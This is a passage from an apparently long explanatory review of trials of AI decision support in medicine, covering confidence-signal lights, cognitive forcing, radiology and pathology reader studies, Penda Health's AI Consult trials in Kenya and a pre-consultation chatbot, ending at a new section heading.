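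The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light works. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the software averages their ratings. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it lies between that figure and 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose the benchmark figure is 90%. If two models are fully confident, the third must drop below 70% to turn the light red. (The traffic lights in Kenyan clinics work differently, because they grade the clinician's plan and not the AI's advice.)

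The value of the light depends on how often it is red when the advice is wrong, and tests with planted errors probably overestimate this rate. A strong model can detect that an altered recommendation contradicts the case. But when GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it is also one of the three raters, and the other two may miss the same mistake. Averaging the three ratings limits the effect of one overconfident model, but it doesn't help when all three make the same error.

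The share of wrong recommendations also matters. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights are justified. If 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 45 justified red lights and 95 false alarms, so about a third of the red lights are justified. Physicians who learn this may start to ignore red lights, as clinicians do with other alerts that are usually false.

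A wrong green light could do more damage than no light, because it presents the AI's mistake as one that three models have checked. Suppose a simplified light has only red and green, and clinicians accept 30% of wrong advice without the light, 10% when it is red and 80% when it is green. If the light is red for 90% of wrong recommendations, clinicians accept 17% of them overall. If it is red for only half, they accept 45%. At these invented rates, the light has to be red for more than about 71% of the AI's errors for clinicians to accept less wrong advice than they would without it. The trial's strict threshold for green should make wrong green lights rare, and the registration specifies that the usual safety warnings stay on the screen beside them.

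The 7.6 points also combine the effects of the light and the benchmark figure, since the treatment group always saw both. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so a physician cannot use it to decide which recommendation to doubt, but it could make her more suspicious of all of them. That suspicion might raise scores when half the advice is wrong but lower them when nearly all of it is right. A score averaged over all six vignettes cannot show whether the signals made physicians reject some of the three sound recommendations.

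A trial with four groups (neither signal, the benchmark figure alone, the light alone, and both) would separate the effects of the two signals. A fifth group whose lights changed colour at random would show whether physicians used the information or just read more carefully because a light beside the text drew their attention. The light also gives physicians the opinions of two further AI models, so the gain may come partly from better advice rather than better judgement of the same advice.

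### Making the clinician stop and think

Even a good explanation or an accurate confidence signal doesn't help a clinician who ignores it. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and pushes a person to analyse the problem. Clinicians have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

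Researchers tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with AI advice. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button.

The researchers analysed results from 199 members of the public who took part online. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

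| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. Forcing did not clearly improve accuracy across all meals, and the three forcing designs did not differ measurably. Some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this made no measurable difference either.

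Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy stayed flat, which implies that accuracy fell on the rest. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. This rough estimate suggests that forcing made people warier of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The gain and loss roughly cancel when the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases. If the same changes occurred with an AI that is wrong in one case in twenty, overall accuracy would fall by about 4 points.

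Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did best on the AI's mistakes with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greater for participants who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they found the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without, while the others showed no clear improvement on that measure. Buçinca and colleagues did not include time among their outcomes, but a 30-second wait for each of 30 patients would add 15 minutes to a clinician's day.

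Choosing a side dish is very different from diagnosing a clot, and the evidence from clinicians is less direct. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the closest test, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice brought no clear advantage when the AI was usually right, as the results for all meals would suggest. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and proposed a management plan before and after receiving AI advice. However, the study randomized the patient's race and sex, so it cannot show what committing first contributed.

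Both of Qazi's trials let physicians decide whether to consult the AI, much like the design in which clinicians press a button to see its advice. Errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial, so letting clinicians choose whether to see the advice is not enough protection by itself. Neither trial had a group that saw the advice automatically, and the errors might have misled such a group even more.

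Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to pause only in the few cases where software predicts that a pause would substantially improve the decision. A hospital could, for example, require a physician to write down an alternative diagnosis whenever the warning light is red. This would take little time and leave most good advice uninterrupted. But the pause would depend on the same light, so if all three models made the same mistake, the light would be green and the physician would not have to pause.

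## Studies of clinicians reading medical images with and without AI

Working through a written case can take ten minutes or more, so most vignette trials collect only a few decisions from each clinician. A pathologist can often read a case in a minute or two, so researchers who study image reading can collect thousands of decisions from a small group.

Most studies comparing how clinicians read medical images with and without AI use a crossover design. Several clinicians read the same images twice, once with AI and once without, and the researchers compare every answer with a reference diagnosis, such as the result of later surgery. Because the same people read the same images both times, differences in reader skill or case difficulty don't favour either condition. The two readings are separated by a washout period of some weeks, which gives the readers time to forget the images.

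The order of the readings also matters. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, every radiologist read first without AI and then with it. The gap between readings averaged six days and was sometimes less than one. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% of 240 readings. That difference could be due to chance, and even a statistically clear difference might have come from memory or practice. A better design randomly assigns half of the readers to start with the AI. The researchers can then also analyse the first readings alone, before anyone could remember the images.

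The AI's errors in these studies are usually ones it really makes, unlike the false suggestions in the mammography experiment, but the mix of cases seldom matches what clinicians see at work. One task in the lung pathology trial described below used frozen sections, which pathologists examine while the patient is still in surgery. The investigators chose cases in which the original pathologist had expressed doubt, and 46% of them were malignant, compared with 89% among consecutive patients at the same hospital. Readers may judge a doubtful slide differently if they expect cancer in half the slides rather than in nearly all of them. Mistakes in a reader study also harm nobody, so only trials in live care, such as the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, can show how clinicians read when a mistake could harm a patient.

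### How widely the effect varies between radiologists

An average can hide the readers whom AI makes worse. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings was present. The AI displayed its own probabilities but did not mark the image. 107 of the radiologists read 30 cases with the AI and 30 different cases without it, and the other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it.

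The researchers defined error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, and measured the AI's benefit as the reduction in that error. Across all findings, AI reduced error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and increased it by 1.3 points for the one who lost most. These effects are modest compared with the radiologists' average errors without AI, which ranged from 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

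Yu and colleagues combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more from AI. The half predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the other half gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the halves by about 0.83 points. Given the margins of error, the real difference could be perhaps 0.4 points, but not close to 0.83.

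Radiologists' unaided skill did not clearly predict how much they benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit, but no clear relationship remained when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. As with the Madrid trial's results by case difficulty, chance can look like benefit, because a radiologist who does unusually badly without AI will probably do better next time, even without it.

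Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were usually also more accurate with it. Similarly, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a pooled analysis, found that when both groups used AI, junior clinicians did worse than senior ones, after adjusting for the type of scan.

The AI's accuracy did predict the benefit. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, though this estimate comes from only 371 observations, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate band. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists' estimates improved by 2.7 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, and worsened by 2.9 points when it was 20 to 40 points too high. Yu and colleagues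 warn against inferring how radiologists think from these results, because the AI's errors are correlated with other features of the case.

However, better AI doesn't guarantee a measurable gain. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

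### Weighing the AI against one's own reading

Four of the same researchers had already examined why radiologists gain so little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. In simplified form, their model of how a radiologist revises an opinion is:

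log(final odds) = log(own odds) + w × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, as in the embolism example. An ideal reader gives it a weight w of 1 and calculates it given what she has already seen, because she and the AI are looking at the same image and her odds already reflect some of the same evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists departed from this ideal by giving the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and by treating it as if it were independent of their own reading. In an invented example that combines both errors, a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a prediction that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it a weight of 0.5, she multiplies her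 odds by three, the square root of nine, and arrives at a probability of 43%.

| What the AI's prediction adds to her own reading | Correct ratio | Correct probability | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she has already counted the same shadow | 1 | 20% | 43% |
| Some new evidence | 3 | 43% | 43% |
| Entirely new evidence | 9 | 69% | 43% |

The same radiologist therefore relies on the AI too much in one case and too little in another. Telling her to trust the AI more would move her closer to the right answer in the last row but further from it in the first. She needs to know whether the AI has noticed something she has not, which she cannot learn from a probability alone.

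Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This supports deferral systems such as CoDoC, although it depends on how accurate the particular radiologist and AI are.

### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions*, which found that participants moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate, also tested whether those moves made them more accurate. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then estimated it again with the AI two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

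Participants' estimates were on average 14.4 percentage points from the reference value without the AI and 12.0 points with it. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing. Below that level, the test may miss a mutation that would guide treatment. The AI looks worse by this measure, because participants followed it from the correct side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, and from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29.

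The two measures can give different results because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross the cutoff for a suitable sample. If the true share is 27%, a pathologist who changes her estimate from 33% to 22% reduces her error from 6 points to 5 but wrongly concludes that the sample is unsuitable. Few of the 38 harmful changes can have ended this close to the truth, since the final estimates in those cases were off by 24 points on average.

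The reported automation bias rate of 7% is these 38 changes divided by all 560 estimates, not just those in which the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff. Some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, the margin of error on that difference is at least 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. On average, they moved 54% of the way towards its estimate, compared with 48% without the countdown, a difference that would seldom arise by chance.

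Participants also seemed to recognise some bad advice. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference may be due to regression to the mean, which Yu and colleagues guarded against. Participants whose first estimates were badly wrong would tend to give better ones two weeks later even without advice, and if the AI's estimate happened to be near the truth, they would appear to have followed it.

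More experienced participants shifted their judgements less towards the AI's. This is consistent with Yu's finding that experience is a poor predictor of how much a clinician benefits from AI, because pathologists who shift less reject some good advice as well as bad advice.

### Lung pathology with a much more accurate AI

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger crossover trial of an AI called PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each read 658 cases with and without it, four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which condition came first. They had to tell whether a cancer had begun in the lung or spread there, whether a frozen section was benign or malignant, which type of lung cancer was present, and where a tumour had started.

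With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. All eight pathologists improved. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.3 times as high with the AI, and 2.5 times as high when the researchers counted only the first reading of each case, so the pathologists' memory of cases from an earlier reading is unlikely to explain the gain.

The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points in accuracy and the four senior ones 4.4, which seems to conflict with Yu's results. But the juniors had more room to improve, since unaided juniors were right about 76% of the time, unaided seniors about 91%, and the AI alone 97.7%. The juniors closed about 57% of their gap to the AI and the seniors about 64%, so there is little sign that juniors made better use of it.

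Agreement between the pathologists also increased, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) rising from 0.55 to 0.76. Higher agreement is good when the AI is right, but people who see the same prediction will agree more often even when it is wrong. A second pathologist who uses the same AI is therefore a less independent check on the first.

Guo and colleagues report several figures for harm, whose meaning depends on how harm is defined. The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Each pair contains one pathologist's diagnoses of one case with and without the AI. Readers can use the published categories to sort the pairs by who was right.

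| Who was right separately | Pairs of readings | Pathologist right with AI | Pathologist wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4,347 | 4,327 | 20 |
| Only the AI | 797 | 473 | 324 |
| Only the pathologist | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Neither | 86 | 4 | 82 |

"Accuracy loss after AI" covers the 32 pairs in which the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. In 20 of these the AI was right, so following its prediction cannot have caused the mistake. These are probably the lapses that occur whenever people read a case twice. In the other 12, the AI was wrong and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer, which the researchers call "strict erroneous-AI adoption harm".

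Even among those 12, not all are cases where a pathologist gave up an earlier diagnosis when reading with the AI. Half of the pathologists read with the AI first and made their unaided diagnosis four weeks later, so for them the comparison shows only that the two readings differed.

In the paper, pathologists gave the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings where it erred (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so the AI evidently failed on cases that people find hard too. The harmful switch rate is a fairer measure of the AI's influence. Of the 34 readings in which the AI was wrong but the pathologist was right without it, 12 ended in the AI's error (35%). This is close to the 36% for endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' reanalysis.

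That rate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. All eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, so the 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases. With a different 15 cases, the rate might have been much higher or lower.

Underreliance reduced accuracy far more than overreliance did in this trial. Pathologists stayed wrong in 324 readings where the AI was right and adopted its error in only 12, which is why they finished 6 points below the AI alone. Guo and colleagues call for interfaces that help pathologists decide when to trust the AI, and suggest testing confidence signals and marks on the image. Based on these counts, such an interface should be judged mainly by how often it leads pathologists to accept correct advice they would otherwise reject. One that only made them more suspicious of the AI could have prevented at most 12 errors in this trial, and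 might have added to the 324.

### The AI's error rate and the reader's behaviour

Harmful changes made up 6.8% of AI-assisted estimates in the tumour cell experiment and 0.23% of readings in the lung trial, a thirtyfold difference. It is tempting to conclude that the lung pathologists were much better at resisting bad advice. But as the formula for uplift implies, the harm also depends on how often only the clinician is right. Splitting that share into two parts gives:

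harm = AI's error rate × share of those errors where the clinician is right alone × harmful switch rate

In the lung trial, the rate is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 2.3 spoiled readings per 1,000. In the table, one or two of these numbers change at a time.

| | AI wrong | Clinician right alone in those cases | Harmful switch rate | Spoiled decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung trial | 2.3% | 28% | 35% | 2.3 |
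| Readers twice as easily misled | 2.3% | 28% | 70% | 4.6 |
| Less accurate AI | 10% | 28% | 35% | 10 |
| Less accurate AI that also fails on easier cases | 10% | 83% | 35% | 29 |

Readers who behave the same way can thus do about 13 times as much harm with a worse AI. The tumour cell results may be an example. If those participants gave up correct answers at the lung pathologists' rate of 35%, their 38 harmful changes would have come from about 108 estimates in which only the participant was on the correct side of the line, or one in five of all estimates. An AI with substantial errors on half of the images could well have produced that many. The two groups may therefore have been about equally easy to mislead, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

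The AI's accuracy also affects how its benefits compare with its harms. When pathologists in the lung trial followed the AI, they corrected 473 wrong readings and changed 12 correct ones to wrong, while those in the tumour cell experiment corrected 29 and changed 38 to wrong.

A hospital that buys PulmoFoundation may not get the lung trial's low rate of harm, because the trial took place at the hospital whose slides had trained the AI for these tasks. At two other hospitals, the AI was worse at telling primary from metastatic tumours in surgical specimens, with an area under the curve 0.09 and 0.12 lower than at the trial hospital. If the AI also made more errors on the slides that pathologists read with it, harm would rise even if the pathologists were no more easily misled by each error.

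## Trials in live care

Trials in live care test an interface on clinicians treating their ordinary patients, under working conditions that written cases and reader studies leave out. Such trials are scarce, as Chen and colleagues' count showed.

### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. In 2024, Penda added an LLM to its electronic records. Officers had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, AI Consult, launched in January 2025 and runs automatically. Whenever an officer moves on after filling in one of the main fields (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the record system sends the text entered so far to GPT-4o, which replies in under three seconds on average.

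A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. AI Consult is therefore a critiquing system that comments step by step.

Penda worked out these details by trial and error. Its developers first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Before the developers added the green tick, officers waited in case a warning was coming. Early versions also produced so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that the developers had to relax the threshold.

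### Fewer errors in the written record

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without access to it. For officers without access, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the advice it would have given without showing it. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales. The researchers counted the two lowest grades as errors.

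The main results exclude the first month, when officers were getting used to the tool. After that, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

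Error rates this high partly reflect the grading. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Such random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. A bigger concern is that the graders saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Officers with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0), and the extra time alone could have helped.

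OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study. Its staff co-authored the paper, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded grading limit how much this could have biased the results, but OpenAI's involvement made an independent trial more valuable.

During the first month, the alerts seemed to achieve little. Officers with AI Consult left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told each officer how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after the coaching began (13%, against 4% in the first month), although that difference could be due to chance. Ranking officers by unresolved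 alerts has a risk, because an officer can sometimes turn a red alert green by rewording the note.

Errors were most common after a red signal and least common after a green one. Graders found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits in which the last signal about the diagnosis was red, 35% in which it was yellow and 21% in which it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. Graders therefore still found a treatment error in about a third of visits in which the last treatment signal was green, so an officer who took a green tick as confirmation of the plan would often have been mistaken.

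### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A second study began four days after that one ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the same record system with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

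Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to check for treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two Kenyan family physicians then independently reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew whether a patient's officer had used the AI.

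Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, it was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), in favour of the AI.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients analysed saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic. The table illustrates this with an invented trial at two clinics.

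| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most of its patients attended the high-risk clinic. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model avoids this by giving each clinic and each officer its own underlying failure rate. It also gives less weight to each patient of a very busy officer, because an officer's patients tend to have similar results. In the raw count, a few busy officers with many failures could considerably change the total.

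The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that AI Consult works. It is based on 196 failures, and its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Their estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

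There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. With so few events, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm, as the paper acknowledges.

### Better plans, unchanged prescribing

The expert panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), the completeness of the notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27) and the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). If 70% of plans were appropriate without the AI, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise the share to 80%. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) incorrectly describes the officers with AI Consult as "about 70% more likely" to record a good plan.

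Prescribing did not measurably change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. The odds ratio was 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) for correct antibiotic use and 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) for incorrect use of malaria drugs. The malaria estimate comes from only 59 patients, so the trial could have missed a large change in either direction. Officers with the tool also did not clearly differ from those without it in how often they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient in model fees.

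Surprisingly, treatment plans improved while prescriptions stayed the same. The groups in which the trial checked prescribing may have been too small to show a difference. In the 2025 study, however, graders found fewer inappropriate medicines among officers with the tool. The gain may instead lie mostly in the plans' follow-up instructions and advice to the patient. Some of it may also exist only in the notes, because the record system lets officers copy in the AI's suggestions, which make a plan look better whether or not anyone acts on them.

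### A thousand red alerts

To see what officers did with the most serious warnings, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the decisions that followed.

| Question | Panel's findings, out of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate 42 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
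| Was the officer's choice to follow it or not justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

In most unjustified choices, officers rejected good advice, wholly or partly, rather than accepting bad advice. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices concerned advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. Unless the panel faulted officers for fully following such advice, the officers in these cases followed it only partly or not at all. Overreliance had far fewer chances to cause harm, because only 42 alerts contained poor advice.

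This is the clearest evidence of underreliance from live care, but it probably overstates the problem. The panel worked from the record, while the officer had the patient in the room. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient vomited everything, and another asked for more suggestions that used locally available drugs. Some of the advice may also have been appropriate but unnecessary, since graders in that study found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red signal on the diagnosis. Some of the 573 officers who partly followed the advice may have improved on it, as the intensive care physicians who adapted poor sepsis recommendations seem to have done.

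Even so, an ignored alert can matter a great deal. Penda's safety reports from the 2025 study include two deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose officer did not have the tool. The tool, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer did have the tool. Red alerts recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because pop-ups did not yet appear reliably. Apparent underreliance in the data may therefore be the result of a software fault.

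The randomised trial measured the effect of offering AI Consult to officers, who used it as they chose and had no added incentive to follow its advice. They fully followed only about one red alert in five. Officers who follow more of the good advice might get better results, but the trial cannot show how much better.

### From better decisions to better outcomes

Better decisions reach patients only in the cases where the old decision would have done harm:

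failures prevented = errors prevented × share of those errors that would have led to a failure

In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in twenty of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the rate from 2.0% to 1.64%. A study would need about 65,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, using the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer. The trial analysed 9,347 because its investigators had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. AI Consult could achieve that fall only if about one in seven of the errors it prevented would otherwise have caused a failure.

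One in seven is a lot to expect in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold gets better with or without an antibiotic. The decisions that matter most may also take years to show their effect. An officer who notices high blood pressure might prevent a stroke ten years later, but not within 14 days.

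Hospital admission and death are less ambiguous than treatment failure, but they are even rarer, affecting 17 patients (0.4%) in the control group and 14 (0.3%) in the AI group. By the same calculation, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 180,000 patients. The trial's sponsor commissioned two academics to look into this. They also estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend their trial.

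The outcome measure may count some good decisions as bad ones, because the trial's definition of treatment failure included return visits with unresolved symptoms. Patients who expect an antibiotic and leave without one may well come back or go elsewhere. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

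The control group may also have benefited from the AI. Officers with and without it worked in the same clinics, and one officer in the 2025 survey wrote that the improvement in notes had spread to colleagues who did not have the tool. Some control officers may also have used AI Consult until a few days before the trial. Among officers with the tool in the 2025 study, the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. If control officers had learned the same habits and kept them after losing the tool, the trial would underestimate its effect.

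A real benefit might not show up in the results for these reasons, but this does not establish that one exists. The results are equally consistent with a tool that improves notes much more than it improves care.

### A chatbot before the consultation

Unlike AI Consult, which comments while the clinician works, the chatbot PreA prepares a report for the specialist to read just before the consultation. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. PreA interviews patients on their phones for about three and a half minutes, then writes up their history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

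The trial took place at two busy hospitals in western China, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those without it, a reduction of 28.7% (22.7% to 34.8%). Even after spending about 15 seconds reading each report, the specialists saved more than a minute per patient. They also rated PreA's reports as far more helpful than the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

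To stop specialists from pasting the AI's text into their notes, the researchers displayed the report only on the patient's phone. They then tested whether it had still influenced the notes by training a classifier to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its "PreA" labels that are correct with the share of PreA notes it finds, was 0.57. About two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients, so tossing a coin for each note would also have scored 0.57. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments per patient did not clearly differ between the two groups either. Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the AI's content.

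The test does rule out wholesale copying, but it is a weak test of automation bias. A specialist who would have diagnosed asthma but accepts PreA's suggestion of bronchitis still writes an ordinary short note with one diagnosis, which would leave little for a classifier to detect. Over a quarter of the notes contained no diagnosis. In the rest, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's report more than nine times in ten. That could mean that PreA was usually right, that the specialists followed it, or that its lists were broad enough to include most answers.

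If patients in the control group had also talked to PreA, with the report hidden from the specialist (shadow mode), the researchers could have compared how often specialists agreed with reports they had seen and with reports they had not. The Madrid trial made this comparison.

The researchers' conclusion also limits what they can claim for PreA. If its reports changed no decisions, they cannot have improved any, and the benefit was in time and communication. Still, about 65% of the specialists called PreA useful for clinical decisions, and most of those valued its diagnostic suggestions. The trial did not measure whether patients' health improved.

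### Dividing the work differently in breast screening

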